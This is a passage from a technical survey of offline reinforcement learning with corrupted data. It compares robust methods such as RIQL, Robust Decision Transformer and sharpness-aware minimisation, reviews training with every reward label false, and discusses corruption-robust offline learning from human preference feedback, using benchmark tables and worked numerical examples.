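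Some errors even help. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) includes a test case in which the old data overstate the mean of the best of five arms and understate the means of the others, which makes the best arm easier to find even though every mean is wrong.

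## Experiments on pretraining with noisy data

The theorems bound the worst case, and a real log may never come close to it. To measure how much performance a given algorithm loses, researchers train it on corrupted benchmark data. Yang and colleagues set the usual protocol in 2023. They took the medium-replay datasets for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah and corrupted 30% of the transitions, one field at a time, with the random and adversarial attacks described earlier. They trained each algorithm for three million steps with four random seeds, then tested each policy for ten episodes in an uncorrupted simulator.

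### How seven algorithms fared

Yang and colleagues tested four offline methods besides behavioural cloning, IQL and their own RIQL. EDAC and MSG, which are among the strongest methods on clean data, train an ensemble of critics and give low values to actions on which the critics disagree. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains its critic to give low values to actions outside the dataset. SQL is closely related to IQL. Each of the first four columns below averages the normalised scores for the three tasks under random corruption of one field, and the last two average all twelve settings.

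| Method | State | Action | Reward | Next state | All random | All adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 20.5 |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 21.7 |
| MSG | 2.1 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 7.2 | 17.0 | 13.7 |
| CQL | 23.7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 9.9 | 35.5 | 26.6 |
| SQL | 3.3 | 64.1 | 42.6 | 25.0 | 33.8 | 25.8 |
| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 | 43.6 | 33.1 |
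| RIQL | 39.4 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 56.2 |

Compared with training on clean data, random corruption lowered EDAC's score by an average of 68.5%, MSG's by 61.5%, IQL's by 31.2% and behavioural cloning's by 0.4%. On Walker2d, EDAC and MSG did badly even when only 10% of the states, rewards or next states were corrupted. With random errors in the actions, however, EDAC scored 100.8 on Hopper, more than any other method.

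The figure for behavioural cloning is less impressive than it looks. The method never uses rewards or next states, so half of the twelve settings could not affect it, and its scores in those two columns are identical. Its score was also low to begin with, and IQL remained well ahead even after losing almost a third of its own.

Yang and colleagues describe IQL as resilient to corrupted states, actions and rewards, but not to corrupted next states. That description fits Hopper, where IQL scored 52.0 with corrupted states, 76.3 with corrupted actions, 69.7 with corrupted rewards and 1.3 with corrupted next states. On HalfCheetah, however, corrupted states reduced IQL's score to 21.4, well below behavioural cloning's 33.4.

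Adversarial corruption did more damage than random corruption overall, but adversarial attacks on rewards often did less. EDAC scored 57.3 on Walker2d when 30% of the rewards had their signs flipped, and 4.3 when 30% were replaced with random numbers between −30 and 30. If seven of ten similar records have a reward of *r* and three have −*r*, their average is 0.4*r*, which is smaller than *r* but still ranks good steps above bad ones. The random rewards average out to zero, but individual values can be many times larger than a real reward.

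### Why imitation resists noise

IQL differs from EDAC in how it trains both the critic and the policy. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues tested variants of IQL on Hopper and Walker2d with all four fields corrupted at a rate of 0.1. Removing the expectile from the value loss, or setting τ to 0.5, lowered the scores somewhat. When they kept the expectile but replaced weighted imitation with gradient ascent on Q, which trains the policy to choose the actions the critic rates highest, the score fell almost to zero, below behavioural cloning. They concluded that IQL is robust mainly because of how it trains the policy.

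For a deterministic policy, which outputs a single action, the imitation loss becomes a weighted squared distance to the recorded actions, so the policy learns their weighted average. Suppose the log holds ten equally weighted records of about the same posture, all with a true torque of 0.40, and three of the recorded torques are off by 0.30, −0.45 and 0.10. The average of all ten is 0.395, only 0.005 below the true torque. A policy that follows the gradient of Q is not tied to the recorded actions in this way and will move towards any torque whose value the corrupted critic overestimates.

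Averaging cancels errors only if they point in different directions. If an adversary lowers the same three torques by 0.50 each, the average drops by 0.15. Behavioural cloning was accordingly more sensitive to adversarial actions than to random ones, falling from 36.2 to 14.0 on HalfCheetah and from 18.1 to 5.4 on Walker2d. A sensor or motor encoder with a constant offset would also produce errors that do not cancel.

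False states are harder to average away because they pair a good action with the wrong posture. This may explain why SQL averaged only 3.3 with corrupted states, even though Yang and colleagues also class it as a weighted-imitation method. Imitation seems necessary for the robustness they observed, but it isn't sufficient.

### Altered next states and heavy-tailed targets

IQL's weak point is the target for its critic, *r* + γV(*s′*). Yang and colleagues trained IQL on each version of the Hopper data, then drew 2,048 samples and examined the distribution of the targets. Corrupted rewards left it much as it was. Corrupted next states gave it a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values were far more common than in a normal distribution. They measured this by the kurtosis of the targets $X_i$ around their mean $\bar X$:

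$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (X_i-\bar X)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (X_i-\bar X)^2\right)^2}$$

Kurtosis is very sensitive to a few outliers because it uses the fourth power of each target's distance from the mean. If 98 of 100 targets lie 1 unit from the mean and the other two lie 20 units away on opposite sides, the kurtosis is about 40, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. In the experiments, higher kurtosis generally went with lower final returns.

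A false reward can shift a target by at most about 30 units. A false next state changes the target through V, which has no such limit. IQL makes this worse because its value loss trains V on the recorded states, and an altered next state is not among them, since the experimenters corrupt the two copies of each state separately. V therefore has to extrapolate to a posture that may be physically impossible, such as a leg swinging forward while the joint angles show it behind the body. No term in the loss directly corrects the value there. Bootstrapping then carries the error into Q, and from Q into V at other states.

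### RIQL's three changes

RIQL keeps the structure of IQL but normalises the states, replaces the squared error in the Q loss, and uses several critics instead of two. Earlier work had found that normalisation makes little difference in offline RL, but Yang and colleagues found that with corrupted data it improved IQL in most settings, probably because it stops features with large numerical values from dominating.

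For the Q loss, they use the Huber loss, a standard tool of robust statistics:

$$\ell_\delta(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{x^2}{2\delta} & \text{if } |x|\le\delta\\[4pt] |x|-\dfrac{\delta}{2} & \text{if } |x|>\delta\end{cases}$$

It is quadratic for errors up to δ and linear beyond that. The robot's record in the earlier example had a clean target of 100.5, and a target of 41.1 if a false next state resembled a fall. If the critic's current estimate is 100, the two errors are 0.5 and −58.9. The slope of the loss determines how hard each error pulls on the critic:

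| Error | Squared loss | Size of slope | Huber loss (δ = 1) | Size of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ordinary) | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| −58.9 (extreme) | 3,469 | 117.8 | 58.4 | 1.0 |

The false record pulls the estimate about 118 times as hard as the true one under squared error, but only twice as hard under the Huber loss. Suppose seven records of the same step have the clean target and three have the false one. Squared error is minimized at their mean, 82.7, while the Huber loss is minimized at about 100.1, where three capped pulls downwards balance seven small pulls upwards. The Huber loss protects the estimate only if false records are a minority among similar steps. If seven of the ten were false, the estimate would settle near 41.

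Yang and colleagues also prove that, when the value function is a lookup table, Huber regression recovers the correct targets as the dataset grows, even if the noise has infinite variance. The error shrinks as 1/√*N* when the noise has moderately heavy tails, and more slowly when the tails are heavier. But they assume that the noise in the target averages zero. An adversary who picks next states with low values violates this assumption. Random noise can too, because almost any disturbance to a well-balanced posture makes it worse.

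The third change is to use a quantile of the critics' estimates instead of their minimum. Standard implementations of IQL train two critics and use the lower estimate, a technique called clipped double Q-learning. Critics tend to disagree more on corrupted records, so taking the minimum lowers the estimated value of those records, which reduces their weight in the policy loss. With one critic instead of two, IQL did worse under most kinds of corruption but better when next states were altered. In that case, the tail was so heavy that taking the minimum at every update drove the values towards very large negative numbers.

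RIQL trains *K* critics and uses the α-quantile of their estimates, interpolating where necessary. If five critics estimate 20, 88, 95, 99 and 103, the minimum is 20, but the quantile is 47.2 at α = 0.1, 88 at α = 0.25 and 95 at α = 0.5. The designer can therefore penalise disagreement without letting one outlying critic set the value. RIQL applies this penalty to records in the dataset, whereas other ensemble methods use disagreement to penalise actions missing from it.

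### RIQL's scores and their dependence on tuning

RIQL had the best score in nine of the twelve settings with random corruption. Its largest gains came with altered next states, where it raised the Walker2d score from 17.7 to 78.2 and the Hopper score from 1.3 to 51.5. It scored 17% lower under random corruption than on clean data, and 22% lower under adversarial corruption. It had the sole best score in eight of the twelve adversarial settings, but CQL scored 78.0 to RIQL's 50.8 on Hopper with adversarial states.

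Yang and colleagues removed RIQL's changes one at a time to see which mattered most, with all four fields corrupted at a rate of 0.2 on Hopper and Walker2d. Every removal lowered the average score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most. As they raised the corruption rate on Walker2d to 0.5, corrupted states remained the hardest case for RIQL.

The harm done by corruption also depends on the quality of the dataset. Yang and colleagues repeated the random attacks, at the same rate and scale, on the medium-expert datasets, which are half expert demonstrations and half middling behaviour. IQL averaged 81.5 and RIQL 95.3. On Hopper with altered next states, IQL scored 69.7, compared with 1.3 in the earlier experiment.

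Part of RIQL's advantage may come from tuning. Yang and colleagues searched 24 combinations of *K*, α and δ, and reported results with different settings for each task and each attack. On HalfCheetah, for example, they used δ = 0.1 for random errors in the states and δ = 3.0 for random errors in the rewards. They kept IQL's two main parameters fixed. A designer with a log of unknown quality would not know which field is corrupted, and would have no clean simulator in which to compare settings.

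Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, reran IQL and RIQL with three seeds and the parameters from the published RIQL code, and their results were less favourable to RIQL. With random errors in the states, IQL averaged 34.7 over the three tasks and RIQL 33.5, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported 33.5 for IQL and 39.4 for RIQL. RIQL kept a clear lead under adversarial corruption, averaging 38.2 against IQL's 22.5 over tests that corrupted either the states or a mixture of fields. Xu and Chen did not corrupt next states, so their rerun does not test RIQL's largest gain.

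### Sequence models and small datasets

The medium-replay logs hold at least 100,000 transitions, but a real project may have far fewer. In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) kept 10% of the trajectories in the locomotion datasets. They added the Kitchen tasks, in which a simulated arm operates kitchen fittings, and 1% of the data for Adroit, in which a simulated hand opens doors, hammers nails and moves objects. They then corrupted 30% of the states, actions or rewards.

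They started with the Decision Transformer, which has no critic. It treats a trajectory as a sequence and learns to predict the next action from recent states, actions and returns-to-go. The return-to-go is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Because the Decision Transformer does not bootstrap, an extreme value at one step cannot spread through a chain of value estimates. It also stores whole trajectories, so each state appears only once and there is no separate next-state field to corrupt.

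Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) adds three techniques, the first of which is embedding dropout. The network turns each input (a state, action or return-to-go) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and during training RDT sets a random 10% to 30% of those numbers to zero. This keeps the policy from relying too heavily on any one number, including those distorted by a false reading. Dropping whole states worked less well because a corrupted trajectory has little redundant information.

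Gaussian weighting deals with false labels, the actions and rewards that the network learns to predict. Each label's loss gets the weight

$$w = e^{-\beta\delta^2}$$

where δ is now the size of the prediction error and β sets how sharply the weight falls. At β = 1, errors of 0.2, 1.5 and 3 receive weights of about 0.96, 0.11 and 0.0001. Under the Huber loss an extreme record keeps a limited pull on the network, but under this weighting the pull almost vanishes. That is an advantage if the record is false. A correct but unusual action, such as a rare recovery from a stumble, also produces a large error at first, and the network may never learn it.

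RDT also edits the dataset. During training it tracks the mean and spread of the prediction errors, and when an action's error is far above the mean, it permanently replaces that action with the network's prediction. It corrects rewards in the same way and then recalculates the returns-to-go. In one test with corrupted actions, the corrected actions converged almost exactly on the true ones. Xu and colleagues left correcting states for later work.

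Under random corruption, RDT averaged 57.8 over all tasks, compared with 45.1 for the plain Decision Transformer, 31.1 for behavioural cloning, 29.3 for RIQL and 3.5 for the uncertainty-weighted method of Ye and colleagues. Under adversarial corruption, RDT averaged 54.3 and the Decision Transformer 41.7. RDT's largest gain over the Decision Transformer came when actions were adversarially corrupted, with a score of 45.3 against 22.1. When Xu and colleagues added the techniques one at a time, Gaussian weighting helped most.

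The ranking depends partly on the choice of tasks. At least some of the Adroit data consist of expert demonstrations, which suit imitation. On the door task with corrupted states, for example, behavioural cloning scored 75.7 and RIQL 39.0. RDT was usually the best method on the reduced locomotion datasets, but with corrupted states it scored only 8.3 on HalfCheetah, 20.3 on Walker2d and 40.8 on Hopper. Giving RIQL's policy a transformer network improved its results considerably, especially on Adroit, though not enough to match RDT overall. Some of the difference between RIQL and RDT therefore comes from the network rather than from RDT's lack of a critic.

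Xu and colleagues also combined corrupted training data with noisy observations at test time. RDT held up best as the test noise increased. RORL, which was designed for noisy test observations, failed after training on corrupted data, so protection against one problem evidently does not carry over to the other.

### Finding and repairing false records

Other researchers have tried to identify false records more directly. Xu and Chen describe two such methods, TRACER and ADG. TRACER, from 2024, is a variational Bayesian method, so it estimates a range of plausible answers instead of a single one. According to Xu and Chen, it learns how the environment responds to actions and flags transitions that don't fit the learned model.

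ADG (2025) repairs the corrupted dataset before reinforcement learning begins. It trains a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to turn noise into realistic data, and uses it to recover the uncorrupted data. A designer could then train any offline algorithm on the repaired dataset, but the diffusion model adds a fairly compute-intensive training stage.

Xu and Chen object that methods like TRACER work only if false records look uncertain or inconsistent. Records with independent random noise usually do. But if a tilt sensor reads 0.1 radians too high in every record, the false states follow one another as smoothly as true ones, and a model trained on them would not detect the error. The same problem could arise with ADG if the diffusion model learns the offset as part of the normal data.

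Repairing the data has one advantage over a robust loss when the designer keeps the offline data for fine-tuning. RIQL limits the influence of false records on the policy but leaves them in the data, whereas RDT and ADG produce a changed dataset that the designer could keep instead.

### Flatter minima, random actions and synthetic records

Xu and Chen themselves left the data alone and changed the optimiser. They suspected that corruption creates sharp minima, where the training loss is low but rises steeply after a small change in the network's weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for flatter ones by solving

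$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|e\|\le\rho} L(\theta+e)$$

At each update, the modified procedure moves the weights θ a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Suppose one minimum has a loss of 1.0 that rises to 3.0 within distance ρ, and another has a loss of 1.2 that rises only to 1.3. The modified procedure favors the second minimum, whereas ordinary training favors the first.

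Applying this technique to the network for V improved IQL in all twelve settings. The average score rose from 34.5 to 44.4 under random corruption and from 22.5 to 36.0 under adversarial corruption. Almost half of the adversarial gain came from a single setting, mixed corruption on Hopper, where the score rose from 16.3 to 55.3 with a standard deviation of 27.9 across three seeds. RIQL's score fell in four of its twelve settings, although Xu and Chen write that the technique consistently improves RIQL as well. They chose ρ separately for each task, algorithm and type of attack.

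Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues tested a policy that generates several candidate actions from random noise in *Drift Q-Learning* (June 2026). Training pulls every candidate towards the recorded action, pushes the candidates apart to keep them diverse, and uses the gradient of Q to move them towards higher values. They collected new data for a cube-moving task and a large ant maze, replacing 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions with uniformly random ones. Drift Q-Learning had the highest success rate on the cube task at every noise level. In the maze, the older method ReBRAC did better at 20% and 30%, and Drift Q-Learning led at 40%.

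Houssaini and colleagues call this data corrupted, but they changed the rule for collecting it. If the simulator carried out the random actions, the log accurately records erratic behaviour. Even if the actions are false labels, random errors in actions were the least harmful kind of corruption for EDAC, which follows the gradient of Q as Drift Q-Learning does. The result does not show that Drift Q-Learning would withstand false states or next states.

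In *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (September 2026), Gao, Zhao and Liu create additional training records by interpolation. For each transition, they find a neighbour with a similar state, either in the adjacent time steps or anywhere in the dataset. They move all four of the transition's fields a small random fraction of the way towards the neighbour's, up to a limit that starts at 0.2. These synthetic records make up half of each training batch. Close neighbours matter because the midpoint between two very different postures may be a posture the robot can't reach.

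Gao and colleagues' main results concern small but accurate datasets. With 10% of the data, ANQ, an offline method, scored a total of 529.6 over twelve locomotion tasks. Augmentation raised this to about 620, compared with 849.9 for ANQ on the full data. They also report better robustness to noise and adversarial attacks on the state, and a smaller loss of performance when the offline data contain noisy transitions.

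Interpolation alone does not remove an error. If a record with a true reward of 1.5 has a neighbour with a false reward of −21.4, moving a fifth of the way towards the neighbour gives a synthetic reward of −3.1. Moving the false record the same distance towards the true one gives −16.8. Any protection must come from smoother estimates over many neighbours, and a large enough error could spread to correct records.

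These experiments differ in what was false and when:

| Study | Altered training data | Noise during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | States, actions, rewards or next states, 30% | None |
| Xu and colleagues | States, actions or rewards, 30% | Observation noise in a separate experiment |
| Xu and Chen | States, or a mixture of states, actions and rewards, 30% | None |
| Houssaini and colleagues | Random actions during collection, 20–40% | None |
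| Gao and colleagues | Noisy transitions in one experiment | State noise and adversarial attacks |

### A finished policy as a starting point

All of these researchers score a policy after its training is over. Fine-tuning would use the same policy to collect new data, and a policy that scores well may not suit this, partly because the main results for IQL and RIQL come from deterministic policies. A robot that is still learning usually needs some randomness in its actions to discover better ones.

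The knee torque in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 0.50 over the whole log. If the true torques in one posture have a standard deviation of only 0.10, randomly corrupting 30% of the actions raises it to about 0.19 but leaves the mean unchanged. A deterministic policy outputs the mean, so the robot walks normally. A policy that has learned the full distribution and samples from it would nearly double the random variation in its torques, which could make the robot fall more often while it explores.

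Yang and colleagues compared the deterministic policy with a Gaussian one, which outputs a mean and adds normally distributed noise during training. With all four fields corrupted at a rate of 0.1, the Gaussian version of IQL generally did worse. The Gaussian version of RIQL was more stable and needed less tuning, but the deterministic version did better on average at higher corruption rates. Yang and colleagues measured only final returns. A later study by He and colleagues examined how corruption changes the shape of the action distribution during fine-tuning.

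Errors in the critic can also go unnoticed. IQL and RIQL weight each recorded action by Q − V, so if both estimates are 40 units too low in some region, the difference is unchanged and the policy scores the same as it would with an accurate critic. The error can matter during fine-tuning, because a critic that undervalues a region steers the policy away from the experience that would correct the error.

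## Wrong reward labels and wrong preference labels

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in a dataset with a false one. Some of the resulting policies did as well as policies trained on the true rewards, or better, which makes them an extreme case of a good policy with a wrong critic.

### Training with every reward false

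Li and colleagues used three false labels: zero for every transition, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. They trained on 15 D4RL datasets, five each for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, with behaviour ranging from random to expert. They compared IQL, CQL and the Decision Transformer with ATAC and PSPI, two methods that train the policy against a critic that gives it the lowest value consistent with the data. For each setting they trained ten agents, tested each for 50 episodes, and scored it by the true reward.

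On Hopper and Walker2d, an episode ends when the robot falls. Li and colleagues deleted the records of these falls, called terminal transitions, from the falsely labelled data. They also trained on true rewards with the terminal transitions deleted, to separate the effect of the labels from that of the deletion. HalfCheetah has no terminal transitions because its episodes never end early.

| Dataset | Method | True rewards | True, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Sign reversed |
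|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| | IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Hopper medium-replay | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| | IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | ATAC | 85.7 | 80.2 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| | IQL | 57.7 | 0.7 | 15.5 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | ATAC | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
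| | IQL | 94.8 | – | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 |

Behavioural cloning scored 53.3, 26.7, 19.3 and 67.9 on these four datasets. On the Hopper medium data, ATAC beat it by a wide margin with every false label, so imitation alone cannot explain the result.

On the Hopper medium-replay data, deleting the terminal transitions, where the hopper falls, lowered IQL's score from 61.0 to 6.1 and CQL's from 79.7 to 4.4, even though every reward was true. False labels therefore cannot explain most of the drop in IQL's score when the rewards are also wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the slowly updated copy of the critic becomes unstable without terminal transitions.

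The experiments also covered 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark. For each task, a scripted controller supplied 10 trajectories, and the same controller with noise added to its actions supplied another 100. Averaged over the tasks, ATAC succeeded in 73% of attempts with true rewards, 72% with zero rewards and 71% with reversed rewards. Behavioural cloning, which uses no rewards, also reached 71%, so the true rewards had added little. IQL's success rates were 69%, 70% and 56%, respectively. Results on individual tasks varied much more. On one that involves inserting an object by hand, ATAC's success rate was 80% with true rewards and 36% with zero rewards.

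The tuning favoured the false labels. For every method except the Decision Transformer, Li and colleagues chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and label, picking the setting with the best true score. A designer who has only false rewards could not tune this way.

### How pessimism can stand in for a reward

Li and colleagues explain the result by the combination of a pessimistic algorithm and a selective dataset. Pessimism gives the policy an incentive to stay within recorded behaviour for the whole episode, which they call a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

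$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r}(d_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi_{c_\mu}(d_0)\le 0,\qquad c_\mu(s,a)=\mathbb{1}[\mu(s,a)=0]$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the false reward, $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and μ is the distribution of state-action pairs in the data. The cost $c_\mu$ is 1 for any pair outside the data, so the constraint forbids actions that will eventually lead to such pairs.

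The proof relies on a property of pessimistic algorithms. The policy they learn does nearly as well as any policy the data cover, under every reward function that matches the labels on the data. One such function is the false reward minus a large penalty for leaving the data. Li and colleagues show that ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms have this property, but their list does not include IQL or CQL.

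To see what the constraint can and cannot do, suppose the walking robot's log holds three torques for one posture. One leads to steady walking, truly worth 1 per step, and another leaves the robot standing still, worth 0 per step. The third makes it stumble, earning 1 per step for three more steps before it falls. If the log stops just before the fall, a pessimistic critic has no data on what follows and might assign it a value of −200. This is twice the worst possible return when γ = 0.99 and no reward is below −1. Li and colleagues used the same floor for ATAC's targets with rewards in that range.

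| Torque | True rewards | Zero rewards | Reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stumble, log stops before the fall | −191.1 | −194.1 | −197.0 |
| Stumble, fall recorded as terminal | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |

If the log contains only walking and stumbling, and stops before the fall, the robot learns to walk whichever labels it gets, because the early end of the bad trajectories takes the place of the reward. Li and colleagues use the term "length bias" for data in which longer trajectories are better. This bias is strong in the Hopper medium data.

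If a dataset also includes standing still, zero rewards no longer distinguish standing from walking, and reversed rewards favour standing. The medium-replay datasets have this weakness because they mix many behaviours, including several ways to stay upright. HalfCheetah cannot fall, so all its trajectories last 1,000 steps and their length carries no information. Its expert dataset is still safe from false labels, because a policy can stay within the data only by acting like the expert.

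The table's last row shows why deleting falls matters. The critic counts no reward after a terminal record, so the value after the fall is 0 rather than −200. With reversed rewards, stumbling then looks better than walking. The experiments therefore depend on correct information about which records are falls, and a log with corrupted termination flags might not give the same protection. In Meta-World, the terminal flag marks success, and Li and colleagues added it themselves. Without it, successful and failed trajectories would have had the same length.

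A robot can also stay upright without walking. Episodes in the random Hopper data last 22 steps on average. Trained on these data with reversed rewards, ATAC kept the robot upright for 959 of 1,000 steps but scored only 30.5.

These results complicate the tests of corruption-robust methods, because a high score with false rewards may come from the dataset rather than the algorithm. Li and colleagues propose measuring this bias by training on all three false labels and computing

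$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat J^\star}{\max\{\hat J^\star-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{rand}},J_{\text{neg}}),\,0\}}$$

where $\hat J^\star$ is the estimated optimal return and the other terms are the true returns of the three policies. If a normalised score of 100 stands for the optimum, ATAC gives about 11.8 for Hopper medium and 1.7 for HalfCheetah medium-expert. The medium-replay data that Yang and colleagues used, including for their random rewards, are less biased than Hopper medium.

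### When the pessimism is relaxed

Li and colleagues trained only offline, so any conclusion about fine-tuning is an inference. Fine-tuning usually weakens the protection. *Adaptive Behavior Cloning Regularization for Stable Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that constraints from offline training slow down online learning, and proposes adjusting the weight of the imitation term based on the agent's performance and stability. If the rewards used to measure performance are wrong, this adjustment could loosen the constraint at the wrong time.

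In the example, the robot will eventually fall while exploring, which ends the episode. The critic then replaces its estimate of −200 with a terminal value of 0. With correct online rewards, walking is now worth 100, stumbling 3 and standing still 0, so new experience repairs the ranking. With zero rewards, all three have the same value, and only what remains of the constraint keeps the policy walking. With reversed rewards, standing still is best and walking is worst, so a robot that walked well after pretraining could get worse with practice, even though its labels are no worse than before.

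Old data can hinder the repair. In the bandit example with a fixed share of old pulls, reversed rewards in half of every batch can cancel the correct ones in the other half.

The simplest remedy is to fine-tune without the offline data. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) reports that a short warm-up period can recalibrate the critic well enough to do this, though its abstract does not mention false labels. Another option is to add a new critic for fine-tuning, but it could learn the same false rewards if its training starts on the offline dataset, as it does in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

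### A changed reward at the transition

The closest experiments change the task between the offline and online phases. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Successor Representations for Task Generalization in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, kept the environment's dynamics fixed but changed the reward function online. As with false labels, the critic starts fine-tuning with values for the wrong objective. But the offline rewards were correct for the old task, so the experiments don't test false labels.

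In a four-room maze, IQL learned the correct values offline but failed to relearn them after Wang and colleagues moved the goal. A method based on successor representations adapted within a few fine-tuning steps. A successor representation M(*s*,*a*,*s′*) is the discounted number of future visits to state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The value function then separates into visits and rewards:

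$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M(s,a,s')\,R(s')$$

Suppose a torque leads to 60 discounted visits to an upright posture, worth 1 each, and 40 to a leaning one, worth 0.5 each, so its value is 80. If the old labels had their signs reversed, the value would be −80, but M would be the same, and the learner would only have to correct two rewards. False rewards can still affect M indirectly, because M describes the future under a particular policy, which the rewards helped to shape.

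For harder tasks, Wang and colleagues train several such representations and several critics, freeze the representations after the offline phase, and update the critics and policy online. They compared this method, ESR-O2O, with PEX, which keeps the pretrained policy beside a new one, and PROTO, which limits how far each update moves the policy. These are the average returns after fine-tuning on the new Meta-World task:

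| Old task → new task | PEX | PROTO | ESR-O2O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer → open drawer | 812 | 396 | 2,278 |
| Open window → close window | 572 | 175 | 2,910 |

The window result for ESR-O2O has a standard deviation of 1,446, so its size is uncertain. The method is also poorly suited to dynamics corruption. Wang and colleagues bound the remaining error by the sum of the representation error and the reward-weight error. Online data reduce the reward-weight error, but a frozen representation keeps what it learned from false next states.

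With a simpler successor method, Wang and colleagues found that a four-legged robot switched from rolling to walking more successfully after pretraining on diverse replay data than on medium or expert data. But Li and colleagues found that diverse data made offline training more sensitive to false rewards. Pretraining on diverse data with false rewards may therefore lead to worse initial behaviour but make the error easier to correct once true rewards are available.

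Designers can also correct the labels and keep the rest of the log. *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes reusing one task's data for other tasks by relabelling it with their rewards, which works because a reward function can score recorded states and actions. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates a reward function from labelled trajectories and uses it to label the rest. A designer who distrusts the old rewards could fit such a function to trusted online rewards and relabel the log, although both papers describe relabelling for offline data. Relabelling would not help if the log lacked good behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that when data is selected in a way that works against the designer's aims, even correct rewards may not produce the right policy.

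### Learning from false preferences

When nobody can write down a reward, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) infers one from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) studies offline RLHF when an attacker alters up to a share ε of the comparisons by changing the stated preferences, the trajectories' features or both.

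They assume that a person prefers trajectory τ¹ to τ⁰ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(\tau^1)-r(\tau^0))}}$$

where *r*(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory. If τ¹ is better by 4, the person chooses it about 98% of the time. The task is a linear MDP with *d* features and episodes of *H* steps, as in the theory of Zhang and colleagues.

The algorithm first fits the reward weights θ by trimmed maximum likelihood:

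$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\ \max_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)N}\ \sum_{n\in S}\log P_\theta(o^n\mid x^n)$$

Here *N* is the number of comparisons, $o^n$ is the stated preference and $x^n$ is the difference between the two trajectories' features. The algorithm alternates between choosing the comparisons that best fit the current weights and refitting the weights to them. With a reward difference of 4, an honest preference usually contributes a log-likelihood of −0.02 and a flipped one −4.0, so the algorithm is likely to leave out the flipped one. It is also likely to leave out a sincere but unusual preference, because it can't distinguish the two. Because an attacker can also alter the features, the version for well-covered data filters out extreme feature values before fitting.

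If the data do not cover every feature direction, many reward functions fit the comparisons almost equally well. Mandal and colleagues therefore keep a confidence set, which contains every θ of bounded size whose average log-likelihood is within ζ of the estimate's, with

$$\zeta = 6\varepsilon H\sqrt d+\frac{2d}{N}\log\frac{HN}{\delta}$$

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. More comparisons shrink only the right-hand term. With ε = 0.01, *H* = 10 and *d* = 4, the left-hand term is already 1.2. A model that treats every comparison as a coin toss has an average log-likelihood of −0.69, so the confidence set would include a reward of zero everywhere. The set becomes informative only at lower corruption rates or for smaller problems.

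The algorithm then looks for the policy with the best worst-case return over the set, relative to a reference policy. It needs the reference because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Suppose the set holds two reward models. Under one, a fast gait beats the reference by 5 and a steady gait beats it by 2. Under the other, the fast gait trails it by 3 and the steady gait beats it by 1. The pessimistic choice is the steady gait, which beats the reference by at least 1.

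With enough data covering all feature directions, the loss relative to the optimal policy grows almost in proportion to ε. If the data cover only a good policy, the guarantee weakens to ε^(1/4). The algorithm searches the confidence set using the method of Zhang and colleagues, which returns a value estimate but no gradient, so it must estimate the gradient from differences between slightly wrong values, which magnifies their error. It also needs on the order of 1/ε³ runs of that method, ignoring factors of *H* and *d*, which is about a million at ε = 0.01. Mandal and colleagues improve the ε^(1/4) rate to √ε with a new algorithm that also returns a gradient, under a different coverage condition. All versions take ε as an input.

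These guarantees cover only the offline policy, so they do not establish whether later online training would remove the effect of false preferences. Online training may not do so by itself, because standard RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy online against that model. The new states are real, but their rewards still come from the old preferences. Fine-tuning against a single estimated model also loses the protection of the confidence set. To correct the rewards, the designer would have to collect new comparisons or obtain a true reward from another source.

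## What fine-tuning keeps from pretraining: studies on clean data

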